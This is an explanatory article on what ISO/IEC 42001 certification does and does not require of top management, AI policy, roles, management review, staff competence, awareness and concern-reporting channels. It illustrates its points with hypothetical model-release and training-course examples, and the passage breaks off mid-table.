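# What ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows about leadership, competence and awareness

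## Background: the standard and the chain behind a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organizations that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence. It sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records it uses to run its AI work, including how managers assess risks and correct failures. An organization that wants outside confirmation can hire a certification body, a private firm that audits the system and issues a certificate if the system meets the standard's requirements.

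A product standard can set a figure that a laboratory tests against, such as the temperature at which a kettle has to switch off. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard and sets no such figure for an AI system. The committee that wrote it could not include one, because the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for standards committees, bar product specifications, test methods and performance levels from management-system standards. This ban appears in both the 2021 edition (ISO/IEC, 2021) and the current one (ISO/IEC, 2026).

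The organization therefore sets its own limits. Under clause 6.1.1, it must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, but no clause defines which risks are acceptable. Two developers could set very different limits and both earn a certificate.

### Origin and layout

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are non-governmental bodies based in Geneva. They work together on information technology, and their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared ISO/IEC 42001. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is dated December 2023. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

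Clauses 1 to 3 contain the scope, references and definitions. The requirements start at clause 4, under which the organization works out its circumstances and sets the boundary of its management system. Clause 5 covers leadership. Clause 6 covers planning, including assessing risks and effects on people and societies. Clause 7 covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents. Under clause 8, the organization carries out what it planned under clause 6. Clause 9 covers checking the results through monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management, meaning the people who direct the organization, or the certified part of it, at the highest level. Clause 10 covers improvement and correcting failures.

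Four annexes follow. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that reduce a risk or hold it steady, and Annex B gives advice on implementing each one. Annexes C and D give background on possible objectives, sources of risk and use in different sectors.

The standard applies to organizations of any size and type, from a clinic that buys an AI scheduling tool to a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. This breadth leaves little room for specific methods. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, calls the text light on detail, which suits organizations that already have their own framework but disappoints those that want a ready-made one.

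### The text that all management-system standards share

ISO/IEC 42001 has much in common with ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. ISO gives all its management-system standards a common text, the harmonized structure (formerly the High Level Structure). It consists of identical clause numbers and titles, core definitions and many ready-made sentences, with "XXX" where each committee inserts its own subject. A company that follows several of these standards can therefore run one system for all of them, and auditors can check them in a single visit.

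The 2021 ISO/IEC rules require every committee that writes a management-system standard with requirements to use the common text. The committee may add bullet points, notes and paragraphs that do not contradict this text, but it must justify any change or deletion in a report. Under the 2026 edition, the committee makes the final decision on deviations, and a coordinating group can advise against one but cannot reject it.

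Clause 4.1 of the AI standard requires every organization to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. This requirement has no particular connection with AI and entered the standard through the common text. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023) explains that ISO's members signed a declaration on climate change in 2021, and that ISO then proposed the sentence for all management-system standards and put it to a vote of its members in spring 2023. The sentence was in the AI standard by December of that year.

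The clauses on leadership, competence and awareness come almost entirely from the common text that ISO management system standards share. The current version of that text, updated on 1 July 2026, is available with its guidance for committees in a Japanese translation, ISO/TMB/TAG対応国内委員会's *MSSのための調和させる構造，及びその利用に関する手引* (2026). It compares with the AI standard as follows.

| Clause of ISO/IEC 42001 | Taken from the common text | Added by the AI committee |
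|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Leadership and commitment | All eight duties of top management; a note on the word "business" | A note on culture |
| 5.2 AI policy | Four conditions on what the policy contains, three on who can see it | A requirement to refer, as relevant, to the organization's other policies; pointers to the annexes and to a related standard |
| 5.3 Roles, responsibilities and authorities | All requirements | A note pointing to a control in Annex A |
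| 7.2 Competence | All requirements; a note with examples such as training and hiring | A note pointing to guidance in Annex B |
| 7.3 Awareness | All requirements | Nothing |

SC 42 added only one requirement to these five clauses, the cross-reference to other policies. The AI-specific content is mainly in the risk and impact assessments of clauses 6 and 8 and in the annexes. An auditor who has checked leadership in a quality-management system will find much the same wording in an AI audit.

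According to the note on culture, a responsible culture that managers establish and model themselves "can be an important demonstration" of leadership. The 2026 guidance from ISO/TMB/TAG対応国内委員会 goes a little further and suggests culture and desired behaviours as an extra topic for the awareness clause, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no such item there. The drafting rules allowed SC 42 to make culture a requirement, but it chose to include only a note.

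### Requirements, guidance and notes

How much that choice matters depends on the verbs. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021), which governs drafting, gives each verb a fixed meaning. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organization must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Notes to a clause explain it or point elsewhere, and a committee is not allowed to put requirements in them.

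An auditor can therefore fail an organization only for not meeting a "shall". Everything else is guidance, which may well shape the auditor's questions, but an organization can't fail for ignoring it alone.

Clause 6.1.4 covers assessing what an AI system could do to individuals and societies. The organization shall document the result and, where appropriate, can make it available to interested parties. A company that writes a thorough assessment therefore meets the clause even if it shows the assessment to nobody outside.

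Even a requirement worded with "shall" does not always call for a record. ISO reminds committees that a duty to "determine" something does not specifically require documents as evidence. Under Clause 7.2, the organization must determine what competence its people need, but the clause prescribes no record for that step. The organization must also have documents that show its people are competent.

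The annexes are less clear about what is binding. Annex A uses "shall" throughout, yet its opening paragraph states that organizations need not use every control on the list. Annex B is labeled "normative", which ordinarily marks a binding part of a standard, but its guidance uses "should". Clause 6.1.3 e), which is binding, requires the organization to consider this guidance when it implements its controls. An organization may therefore depart from the guidance in Annex B, but only after considering it.

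### Controls and the statement of applicability

Clause 6.1.3 sets out how an organization chooses its controls. The organization starts from its risk assessment and decides how to treat each risk. It then determines which controls the treatment needs, compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones, and adds its own where the annex falls short. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

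Control A.3.3, for example, calls for a process through which people can report concerns about the organization's role with respect to an AI system. Suppose a developer decides that it needs this control and lists it in the statement with a reason. Clause 8.1 requires the developer to implement the operational controls it has chosen, so an auditor who finds that the reporting channel is documented but not in operation can record a failure. Annex B adds that the channel should offer confidentiality, anonymity or both, but this is guidance, so the auditor could not fail the developer solely because its channel offers neither.

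The developer could also have left A.3.3 out, but it would then have had to give a reason. Under clause 6.1.3 f), one acceptable reason is that the risk assessment did not show the control to be necessary. The choice of controls therefore depends heavily on the risk assessment, which the organization does itself. The statement of applicability shows readers of a certificate which parts of Annex A the organization took on.

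A note to the definition of the statement of applicability uses "shall", unlike the notes to the clauses, and requires the statement to reflect all identified risks and the controls that address them. Clause 6.1.3 f) mentions only controls and justifications. The clause gives an auditor a stronger basis than the note, but a careful organization will list the risks as well.

### What counts as a failure

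The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. Certification auditors grade nonconformities as major or minor.

An organization can also receive a nonconformity for breaking its own rules. Under ISO guidance, the relevant requirements include those an organization has adopted as an integral part of its management system. If a company's procedure requires a second review before every model release and staff skip it, the auditor has grounds for a nonconformity, even though ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention a second review. An awkward side effect is that a company can conform more easily by setting fewer rules for itself.

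Harm caused by an AI system is not in itself a nonconformity. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example, the auditor would have to trace the episode to a requirement the developer did not meet, such as repeating its risk assessment after a significant change to the system.

When a nonconformity occurs, clause 10.2 requires the organization to correct it, deal with the consequences, look for the causes and check whether similar failures exist elsewhere. The organization must then take any action needed and review whether it worked. It has to remove the cause only if its evaluation shows that this is necessary, and its response must fit the effects of the failure.

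### From standard to certificate

ISO and IEC only write the standard. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates, which the phrase "ISO certified" tends to obscure. An organization can follow the standard without a certificate, and can audit itself or have a customer audit it. In certification, a third party with no stake in the customer's purchase does the audit.

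That third party is the certification body. It sends auditors to compare the management system with the requirements and decides whether to issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, contains rules for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

Each country usually has one accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or COFRAC in France, which checks whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. It does not normally audit the certified companies itself. CEPA reports that UKAS accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026, about two years after the standard came out. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prevent firms without accreditation from selling certificates, so Davies advises organizations to choose a certification body registered with the national accreditation body.

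The accreditation body vouches for the auditing firm, and the auditing firm vouches that a management system met the requirements within a stated scope, meaning the activities, products, sites and units the system covers. Nobody in the chain vouches for a particular model. CEPA writes that the certificates large AI companies now hold confirm a process for managing AI risks and do not guarantee that a chatbot is accurate or safe from misuse.

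The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, on 13 March 2026. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it. In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC published a separate quality-management standard for the EU AI Act, aimed at providers of high-risk AI systems. Once the European Commission formally recognizes that standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the Act. CEPA stresses that this presumption is different from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

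## What top management must do and how roles are assigned

Most requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 apply to "the organization", which can meet them through whatever staff it chooses. Clause 5 and the management review in clause 9.3 apply to top management, which in most companies means the chief executive and a few senior executives. When a certificate covers only one division, top management means the people who run that division.

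An auditor has to establish early who counts as top management. A governance manager who knows the system thoroughly may supply most of the evidence for clause 5, but the duties still belong to the executives.

### The eight duties in clause 5.1

Clause 5.1 contains one "shall", which requires top management to demonstrate leadership and commitment with respect to the AI management system by carrying out all eight listed duties. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the clause does not require a record for any of them. Auditors draw evidence from documents required by other clauses and from what executives and staff tell them, so the examples below are illustrations and not a checklist.

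Top management's first listed duty is to ensure that the AI policy and AI objectives exist and fit the organization's strategic direction. An auditor could compare the objectives with the business plan and ask the chief executive what happens when they conflict. A convincing answer would name a product that the company delayed or changed because of an objective. A company that wants to meet this duty only on paper can choose objectives that fit any strategy, such as promoting trustworthy AI. Clause 6.2 limits this somewhat by requiring objectives to be measurable where practicable.

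Top management must also ensure that the management system's requirements are built into the organization's business processes. A note defines "business" broadly as whatever is core to the organization's purpose, so a non-profit laboratory has business processes too. A launch procedure with a risk assessment that nobody can skip would be good evidence of integration. If a compliance team instead fills in a separate set of files after the product team has decided, the requirements are integrated only on paper, and the dates on those files may reveal this.

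The third duty is to ensure that resources are available. The auditor can ask for a budget, staffing figures and a request that executives granted or turned down with reasons. Testers can say whether they had enough time. But under clause 7.1 the organization determines which resources its management system needs, so it can plan a very small system and fund it in full.

Executives must communicate why effective AI management matters and why people must conform to the requirements. If several engineers remember the chief executive explaining this in connection with a real decision, the auditor has good evidence. An annual email drafted by the compliance team and signed by the chief executive would probably also pass.

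Ensuring that the system achieves its intended results looks like the hardest of the eight duties, since it concerns outcomes. How hard it is depends on the results a company chooses. A developer might aim to reduce the share of harmful answers its model gives, and show the auditor the figures and what executives did when the developer missed its target. Or it might aim to complete every risk assessment on time. The standard doesn't specify which kind of result to choose, so a company can meet this duty without making its products any safer.

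Auditors judge whether top management directs and supports people mainly from what staff tell them. An engineer might describe halting a training run to investigate an odd result, and say that a manager moved the deadline to allow for it. Adding a sentence about AI management to every job description is easier, but it is weaker evidence.

Executives can show that they promote continual improvement by pointing to decisions from earlier reviews and to what changed afterwards. Minor changes recorded in a log, such as new templates and corrected typing errors, also count as improvement.

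Finally, top management must support other relevant roles in showing leadership in their own areas. As evidence, a head of security could describe a decision that the chief executive upheld even though it cost the company money. A company can appear to provide this support by naming "AI champions" in every department without giving them time or authority.

Four of these duties begin with "ensuring", so executives can delegate the work if they check that it gets done. They must carry out the remaining duties (communicating, directing, promoting and supporting) themselves. These duties reveal more about leaders' attitudes but are easier to fake, because the clause sets no minimum for promoting or supporting. An auditor who suspects indifference therefore needs specific evidence related to the clause, such as a chief executive who can't describe the AI policy or a budget request that went unanswered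 for a year.

### Culture in the AI standard and in other ISO standards

Clause 5.1 mentions culture only in a note, and no sentence with "shall" in the standard mentions it, so an auditor cannot record a nonconformity merely because a responsible culture is missing. A note to clause 4.1 also lists culture among the external circumstances an organization can consider, and Annex B advises organizations to let their values and culture inform the AI policy.

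If engineers told an auditor that colleagues who slow down a launch lose promotions, the auditor would have to connect this to a requirement, perhaps the duty to direct and support people who contribute to the AI management system. The auditor would also need evidence that top management had failed to meet that requirement.

Other ISO committees have made culture a requirement. In ISO 45001, the workplace-safety standard, ISO (2018) lists thirteen duties for top management under the same "shall", including "developing, leading and promoting a culture" that supports the system's intended outcomes. When organizations identify hazards, they must also consider leadership, culture, workload and bullying in the same assessment as physical hazards such as unguarded machines.

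ISO 37301, the standard on complying with laws and other obligations, includes a separate subclause on compliance culture in its leadership requirements. ISO (2021) defines this culture as the values, ethics, beliefs and conduct that, together with an organization's structures and controls, produce norms of behaviour that favour compliance. ISO's *Compliance management systems*, the guide to evaluating such systems (ISO 37302), provides separate criteria for compliance culture and for the commitment of the governing body and top management. U4 (2024), an anti-corruption research centre, quotes a similar rule from the anti-bribery standard, ISO 37001, that an organization "shall develop, maintain and promote an anti-bribery culture at all levels".

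The quality standard is the latest to change. ISO published ISO 9001:2026 on 16 September 2026, and DNV, a certification body, reports that clause 5.1.1 now lists promoting quality culture and ethical behaviour among the leadership duties. The clauses on awareness and on the working environment also refer to both. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, from the American standards body, places both within the requirements, as Standards Norway had said of the draft. Companies have three years to switch, and certificates under the 2015 edition can remain valid until 30 September 2029. Until then, whether a quality certificate covers culture depends on which edition it names.

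SGS (2026), another certification body, told manufacturers in August that auditors test behaviour and that a weak culture puts the certificate at risk. SGS sells these audits and wrote before the new edition came out, so this is closer to a seller's prediction than to a finding. The culture duties mostly concern effort, judging by their verbs. Top management has to develop, lead or promote a culture, and workshops and speeches are evidence of that even if nobody behaves differently afterwards. ISO (2018) acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 45001 that adopting the standard will not in itself guarantee safer workplaces.

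Still, a requirement would let auditors cite a clause when the evidence is bad, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no such requirement. SC 42, the committee that wrote the standard, already had ISO 45001 and ISO 37301 as models when it finished the text in 2023.

### The AI policy

Clause 5.2 requires top management to establish an AI policy that suits the organization's purpose, provides a framework for setting AI objectives, and commits the organization to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. The organization must put the policy in writing, refer in it to other policies where relevant, communicate it internally and make it available to interested parties "as appropriate".

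A one-page policy can do all of this. It does not have to mention severe harm or commit the company to reducing risk. ISO 45001 is stricter and requires a workplace-safety policy to include commitments to provide safe and healthy working conditions, eliminate hazards and reduce risks. An AI developer could write a comparable commitment into its own policy, such as holding back any model whose risks exceed a stated limit. Auditors could then treat that commitment as one of the company's own requirements.

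The three policy controls in Annex A add little. A.2.2 calls for a documented policy on developing or using AI systems, but a company that left this control out would still need a policy under clause 5.2. A.2.3 calls for the organization to work out where its other policies, such as those on security or privacy, apply to its AI objectives or could be affected by them. A.2.4 calls for a review of the policy at planned intervals and as needed in between.

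Annex B is more useful for writing the policy. It advises basing the policy on business strategy, legal requirements, how much risk the organization is willing to take and how much risk its AI systems pose. It also recommends principles to guide all AI work and a process for handling exceptions to the policy.

For a developer under commercial pressure, the exceptions process may be the most valuable item on that list, although it is guidance, not a requirement. Without one, an executive who wants to release a model early can quietly set the policy aside, and there may be no record that anyone decided to do so.

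### Assigning roles

Clause 5.3 requires top management to ensure that people have the responsibilities and authorities they need and that the organization communicates who holds them. It names only two responsibilities that top management must assign: ensuring that the AI management system conforms to the standard, and reporting on the system's performance to top management. The same person can hold both. The clause doesn't specify how senior the holder must be, and the holder may have other duties, including launching products.

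Neither responsibility directly concerns a model's safety. The person in charge of conformity must ensure that the company assesses and treats its risks as the standard requires, but could do this well at a company that accepts very high risks.

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a written role chart. Its counterpart in ISO 45001 requires organizations to keep roles and responsibilities as documented information, and a note adds that top management remains accountable even when it assigns responsibility to others. ISO/IEC 42001 has neither the requirement nor the note. Most companies will probably draw up a chart anyway, since it is the easiest thing to show an auditor.

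Control A.3.2 calls for the organization to define and allocate the remaining AI roles and responsibilities according to its needs. The guidance in B.3.2 lists twelve areas that can require a defined role, including risk management, impact assessments, safety, security, human oversight and supplier relationships. These are examples, and the organization can prioritize among them.

B.3.2 also advises defining each role in enough detail for people to do their jobs. A chart with the entry "Safety: head of engineering" shows who is responsible, but not what that person may decide, spend or forbid. Clause 5.3 covers authorities as well as responsibilities, so an auditor can reasonably ask about those powers.

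Clause 6.2 also requires the organization to determine who will be responsible for achieving each AI objective. Control A.10.2 calls for dividing responsibilities between the organization and its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. This matters for a developer whose model runs inside another company's product, because each company may assume that the other is watching for misuse.

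### Management review

Clause 9.3 is the only clause in the standard that requires top management to examine the evidence directly. Top management must review the AI management system at planned intervals to check that it is still suitable, adequate and effective. The organization chooses the intervals, and the clause sets no maximum.

The review must cover the status of earlier actions and any changes in the organization's circumstances or in what interested parties need. It must also cover opportunities for improvement and the system's performance, including trends in nonconformities, monitoring results and audit results. The results of the review must include decisions on those opportunities and on any need to change the system.

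This list does not mention the results of risk assessments or impact assessments, concerns raised by staff, or decisions to release a model. Some of these can reach the review through monitoring results, but under clause 9.1 the organization decides what to monitor. Top management can therefore complete a review that meets clause 9.3 without discussing the most dangerous thing the company's models can do.

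The organization must keep evidence of the review's results but need not record the discussion, so the minutes can be very short. The status of earlier actions is often the most revealing item, because an auditor with two or three sets of minutes can follow a decision from one meeting to the next. The auditor can judge executives' commitment better from an action that disappears between meetings, or that they postpone every year, than from anything in the current minutes.

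### The board, residual risk and the power to stop a release

The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines a governing body as the people accountable for the organization's performance and conformance, such as a board of directors, a supervisory board or trustees. Clauses 4 to 10 never use the term. It appears again only in Annex B, which recommends that the governing body's policies inform the AI policy and refers board members to ISO/IEC 38507, a separate guidance standard.

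A board has no duties of its own under ISO/IEC 42001. Reports on the system's performance go to top management, and internal audit results go to "relevant managers". The standard does not require anyone to tell the board if executives accept a serious risk or auditors find a major failure.

One defence is that ISO/IEC 42001 has to fit small firms, many of which have no separate board. ISO 37301 covers such firms in one sentence, which applies its requirements for the governing body to top management where no separate governing body exists. ISO 37301 includes the governing body in its clauses on leadership and on roles. It also defines the governing body more firmly, as the group to which top management reports and which holds top management accountable.

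The rules on residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, are loose too. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organization to obtain approval from "the designated management" for its treatment plan and for accepting this risk. The standard does not define the phrase. A designated manager need not belong to top management or be independent of the product, so an executive whose bonus depends on a launch can accept its risks. No clause requires more senior approval for larger risks, so the same manager could accept the risk that a chatbot gets restaurant menus wrong and the risk that a model helps people build weapons.

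No clause requires a risk function independent of the people who build and sell the models. The nearest equivalent is internal audit. Under clause 9.2.2, the organization must select auditors and conduct audits to ensure objectivity and impartiality. Internal auditors check whether the management system meets the requirements and whether the organization has implemented it effectively, but they don't have to independently judge whether a particular risk is acceptable.

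ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an organization to give anyone the power to stop a release. A developer that adopts control A.6.2.5 must have a deployment plan and meet "appropriate requirements" before deployment. The guidance in Annex B suggests that these can include management approvals and sign-offs. If a system cannot meet its documented evaluation criteria, Annex B advises the organization to reconsider or manage the deficiencies, so it could still release the system. Requiring a sign-off also does not ensure that someone can stop a release, because the person who signs may be the launch manager, and no clause prevents a colleague from overruling a refusal.

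A developer can fill all these gaps with its own procedures, and auditors can then check whether it follows them. But the certificate alone does not show whether the developer has filled the gaps.

### A model-release decision

A hypothetical developer has just finished a general-purpose model. In testing, the model gave usable help with attacks on industrial control systems in 12 of 200 attempts. The developer's risk criteria allow a release at 4 or fewer. Engineers add a filter, and in a second test the model gives such help in 3 of 200 attempts. The testers had four days, worked only in English and suspect that prompts in other languages may get past the filter. The launch is a week away, and a large customer is waiting.

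The developer could assign the roles in either of these ways.

| Role | Barely conforms | Shows engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring conformity and reporting to top management (5.3) | The head of AI governance, who works for the chief product officer | The head of risk, who works for the chief executive and whose pay does not depend on launches |
| Approving the treatment plan and accepting residual risk (6.1.3) | The chief product officer, for every model | The chief executive, for any model that exceeded the risk limit before treatment |
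| Deciding how long to test | The product team, around the launch date | The head of testing, who works for the head of risk |
| Stopping a release | Nobody by name | The head of risk; only the chief executive can lift the stop, in writing |
| Board | No role | Its risk committee hears within a week of any residual risk the chief executive accepts and any stop the chief executive lifts |

Under the first set of roles, the chief product officer accepts the residual risk on 4 March and the model is released on 10 March. The annual management review takes place on 12 March.

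> The chief executive, chief product officer and head of AI governance attended the management review on 12 March. All earlier actions are complete, and there were no significant changes in circumstances or in the needs of interested parties. There were two minor nonconformities, down from three last year. Monitoring results remain on target, and the internal audit again found no major problems. The new model went out on schedule, and the chief product officer accepted its residual risk. The governance team will update the training slides by September. The management system needs no changes.

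These minutes mention every input listed in clause 9.3 and record the kinds of decisions it calls for. The second test result was below the company's limit, and the designated manager accepted the risk. If the underlying assessments exist, an auditor would struggle to find a nonconformity. The testers recorded their doubts in their own report, which nobody at the meeting was required to read.

The auditor could challenge the company's testing on two grounds. The first is that top management must ensure that resources are available, and the testers may say that four days were too few. But the company never set a minimum, so the auditor has little to measure the four days against. The second, more promising ground is Clause 6.1.2, which requires the organization to design its risk assessment so that repeated assessments can produce valid results. The auditor could ask how an English-only test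 can be valid for a model that answers in dozens of languages, but would need some technical knowledge to think of this question.

In the other version, the developer plans a management review before every major release as well as each quarter. The minutes cover the same required inputs, and then continue:

> The chief executive, chief product officer, head of risk and head of testing met on 6 March for a review before release. The head of testing reported that the filter cut harmful answers from 12 in 200 to 3, but that the team had tested only in English, and she advised against release. The chief product officer wanted to release on 10 March with extra monitoring, because the customer may leave. The head of risk stopped the release, and the chief executive upheld the stop. Two engineers were to move from the product team to testing the next day, and the team was to test five more languages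 before the group met again on 27 March. From that day, 6 March, the management system requires every test before release to cover the languages that most users write in. At the 27 March meeting, the team reported that in two of the five languages, the model gave harmful answers in 11 of 200 attempts. The stop remains in force until the filter meets the limit in all five, and the chief executive will tell the customer and the board's risk committee.

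ISO/IEC 42001 requires neither the stop power nor the board's involvement, so both versions of the company could hold the same certificate. A company could also write good minutes to impress, but much of what these minutes record can be checked against other evidence. The launch date moved, two engineers changed teams, and the head of testing can give her own account of the meeting. An auditor who checks this evidence learns far more about top management than from the minutes alone.

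## What staff must know and how they can raise concerns

In the model-release example, the testers suspected that an English-only test was too narrow. A company needs people who can notice such a problem and a way for them to report it. ISO/IEC 42001 covers competence in clause 7.2, awareness of the management system in clause 7.3, and the reporting of concerns in control A.3.3.

### How clause 7.2 works

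The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Clause 7.2 applies to everyone, including contractors, who works under the organization's control and whose work affects its AI performance. Performance includes the results of both the management system and the AI systems, so the clause covers risk managers and internal auditors as well as engineers.

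For example, a company that tests whether a model helps with attacks on industrial control systems must first determine what competence its testers need. It might decide that they must understand how such systems work, write varied test prompts and judge how much a result from 200 attempts proves.

The company must then ensure that its testers are competent on the basis of appropriate education, training or experience. If two of the five testers have never worked with control systems, the company has to address that gap. A note in the standard lists training, mentoring, reassigning people, hiring and contracting as possible actions. The company could send the two testers on a course or bring in a plant engineer.

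The company must then evaluate whether the action worked. It could give both testers an old model with a known weakness and see whether they find it. This would be a better check than a feedback form at the end of the course, which would mostly show whether they liked the course. The company must also have documents available as evidence of competence, such as the result of that check, a diploma or an employment history.

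Competence is defined as an ability, but clause 7.2 lets a company judge it by education. So the company does not have to test people who already meet its criteria on paper, for example with a diploma.

### The organization sets the bar

One developer could require its testers to have two years of experience in industrial security while another required only a one-hour online course, and both could produce the required documents. The developer with the lower requirement would also find fewer gaps in competence. It would then have less to evaluate, because clause 7.2 requires evaluation only of the actions taken to close gaps.

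Auditors have some room to object because the clause uses the words "necessary" and "appropriate". An auditor can argue that a one-hour course does not prepare anyone to judge attacks on a power plant, but making that argument takes some knowledge of power plants. The company also does not have to record how it chose its criteria, so the auditor may have only a manager's explanation to go on.

Faults in the work itself are often better evidence. If several testers accepted an English-only test of a multilingual model without comment, the auditor can ask what in their training should have made them notice. Guidance for quality auditors takes a similarly broad view. IAF's *Revised ISO 9001 APG Paper on Auditing Competence* (2022), a notice from what was then the international association of accreditation bodies, describes a paper that looks at competence requirements throughout ISO 9001. An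 informal group of auditors and other quality experts wrote the paper.

ISO 45001, the workplace-safety standard, is somewhat stricter about competence than ISO/IEC 42001. Workers must be able to identify hazards to count as competent, and organizations must maintain competence as well as acquire it. Organizations must also emphasize the participation of non-managerial workers in determining competence requirements and evaluating training. Under ISO/IEC 42001, managers can set the competence criteria alone, and these need not include the ability to recognize dangerous behaviour in a model.

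### Listing the people behind a system

An organization that adopts control A.4.6 must document the people who work on an AI system and their competences, from development and verification to decommissioning.

The guidance in B.4.6 advises organizations to consider the need for diverse expertise. Its examples include data scientists, AI researchers, experts in the field where the system will be used, people who oversee the system, and specialists in safety, security and privacy. It also notes that a system can need different people at different stages.

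The control calls for a list but sets no minimum. A developer with 300 engineers and one part-time safety specialist could satisfy it by listing them. The list is still useful because it lets an auditor and the company's managers see the ratio.

Under B.4.2, the more general guidance on resources, an organization should revise the system's design specification or its deployment requirements if such a list shows that a resource is unavailable. For example, a developer with no tester who reads Hindi could hold back the Hindi version until it finds one. Since this is guidance, the developer could also release the Hindi version without one.

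### What clause 7.3 covers

Clause 7.3 requires people to be aware of the AI policy, how they contribute to the effectiveness of the management system (including the benefits of improved AI performance), and the implications of not meeting the system's requirements.

The clause applies to all "persons doing work under the organization's control", whether or not their work affects AI performance, so it covers contractors, agency staff and receptionists. It may also cover the employees of an outside firm that labels training data, depending on how far the organization controls their work, but the standard does not define control in this sense.

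The clause does not require records, and a company can meet it without a course, an attendance list or signed declarations. But attendance alone is not enough, because the requirement is that people "shall be aware". If an auditor asks ten people about the AI policy and none of them has heard of it, the company has a problem even if its attendance list is complete. The equivalent clause in ISO 45001 requires that workers "shall be made aware", which puts more weight on what the organization does.

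The AI standard covers fewer subjects, as the following comparison of the two awareness clauses shows.

| Subject | ISO 45001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy and objectives | Policy |
| Own contribution to the system | Included | Included |
| Not conforming | Implications and potential consequences | Implications |
| Incidents and the results of investigations | Those relevant to the worker | Not included |
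| Hazards and risks | Those relevant to the worker, with the actions decided on | Not included |
| Leaving dangerous work | The ability to leave work that seems an imminent and serious danger, and protection for doing so | Not included |

Clause 7.3 does not require an AI developer to make its engineers aware that its newest model gave usable help with an attack during testing. An engineer could therefore know the whole AI policy without knowing the most dangerous thing the model can do. By contrast, a sawmill with a workplace-safety certificate must make its machine operators aware of a relevant accident at the next saw.

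The ability to leave dangerous work does not carry over directly, because a model rarely endangers the engineers who work on it, and most of the danger falls on people outside the company. The nearest equivalent would be the ability to pause a training run or refuse to sign off a release without being penalized. A developer can write this into its rules and tell staff about it, but the standard does not require it.

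A developer that adopts control A.3.3 has to tell its staff about the reporting channel, because clause 6.1.3 requires organizations to communicate their necessary controls internally. Clause 7.3 does not mention reporting channels, and clause 7.4 requires the organization to decide for itself what to communicate about the management system, when, how and to whom.

### The channel for concerns

Control A.3.3 covers concerns about the organization's role with respect to an AI system at every stage of its life cycle. An engineer could use the reporting channel to question the choice of training data, a planned release or a product that customers have used for years. A separate control, A.8.3, covers reports from users and other interested parties about adverse impacts.

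The guidance in B.3.3 describes a fairly strong channel for reporting concerns. The organization should offer confidentiality or anonymity, promote the channel to employees and contractors, and staff it with qualified people who have powers to investigate and resolve concerns. These people should be able to escalate reports to management promptly, and the organization should respond within an appropriate time. It should also protect both investigators and those who report from reprisals. Including investigators is sensible, since they may have to tell an executive that a launch was reckless.

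The guidance is weaker on concerns about top management. It provides for escalation to management but mentions no route to the board, a regulator or an outside evaluator, though it refers readers to ISO 37002, the standard on whistleblowing. Standards Australia's *AS ISO 37002:2023* (2023), an identical national edition, describes the standard as based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection. Because ISO 37002 consists of guidelines, the reference adds no new requirements.

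Organizations do not have to record in the statement of applicability which parts of the guidance they followed. A customer who finds A.3.3 in a developer's statement therefore learns only that the developer has adopted a reporting process, which could be an independent team with access to test results or an inbox that the head of product reads.

### What an auditor can fail and when the control can be left out

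Once a developer has adopted A.3.3, an auditor can fail it for not running a reporting channel or for never telling staff about it. Clause 8.1 also requires the organization to monitor the effectiveness of its controls and to consider corrective action if they do not achieve the intended results, so an auditor can raise a finding against a developer that has never checked whether its channel works. An auditor can also raise one if the developer promises an answer within ten working days and takes six weeks, because it has broken its own rule.

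The auditor cannot fail the developer merely because investigators lack the powers that B.3.3 recommends, or because the channel has no route to the board. A lack of reports is not a failure in itself either. Staff may have no concerns or may be afraid to raise them, and the auditor would have to ask them which it is.

ISO 45001, the workplace safety standard, requires top management to protect workers from reprisals when they report incidents, hazards or risks, while ISO/IEC 42001 only advises such protection. If a manager demotes a worker for reporting a hazard and executives do nothing, a safety auditor can cite the ISO 45001 requirement. In a similar case, an AI auditor would have to find a company rule against retaliation, or argue that a reporting channel is not really in place if people are punished for using it.

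A company can justify leaving out A.3.3 by citing its risk assessment or, where true, the lack of any external requirement for a reporting channel. The first reason is plausible for a three-person firm that uses a chatbot to answer booking questions. It would be hard to defend at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, because its staff may be the first to see a dangerous test result. An auditor could ask how the company concluded from its risk assessment that those staff need no way to report it. The second reason is not available to a developer that is legally required to run a reporting channel.

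### A course that 98% of staff complete

A hypothetical developer has 400 staff, including 60 contractors. Its procedure requires all of them to take a 30-minute online course on AI management each year, and 392 (98%) have completed it. Three weeks later, the internal audit team gives a five-question test to 80 of the 392, chosen at random.

| Question | Correct answers out of 80 | Where the standard covers it |
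|---|---|---|
| What does the AI policy commit the company to? | 52 (65%) | Clause 7.3 |
| How does your job help the AI management system to work? | 44 (55%) | Clause 7.3 |
| What can happen if a team skips a required risk assessment? | 36 (45%) | Clause 7.3 |
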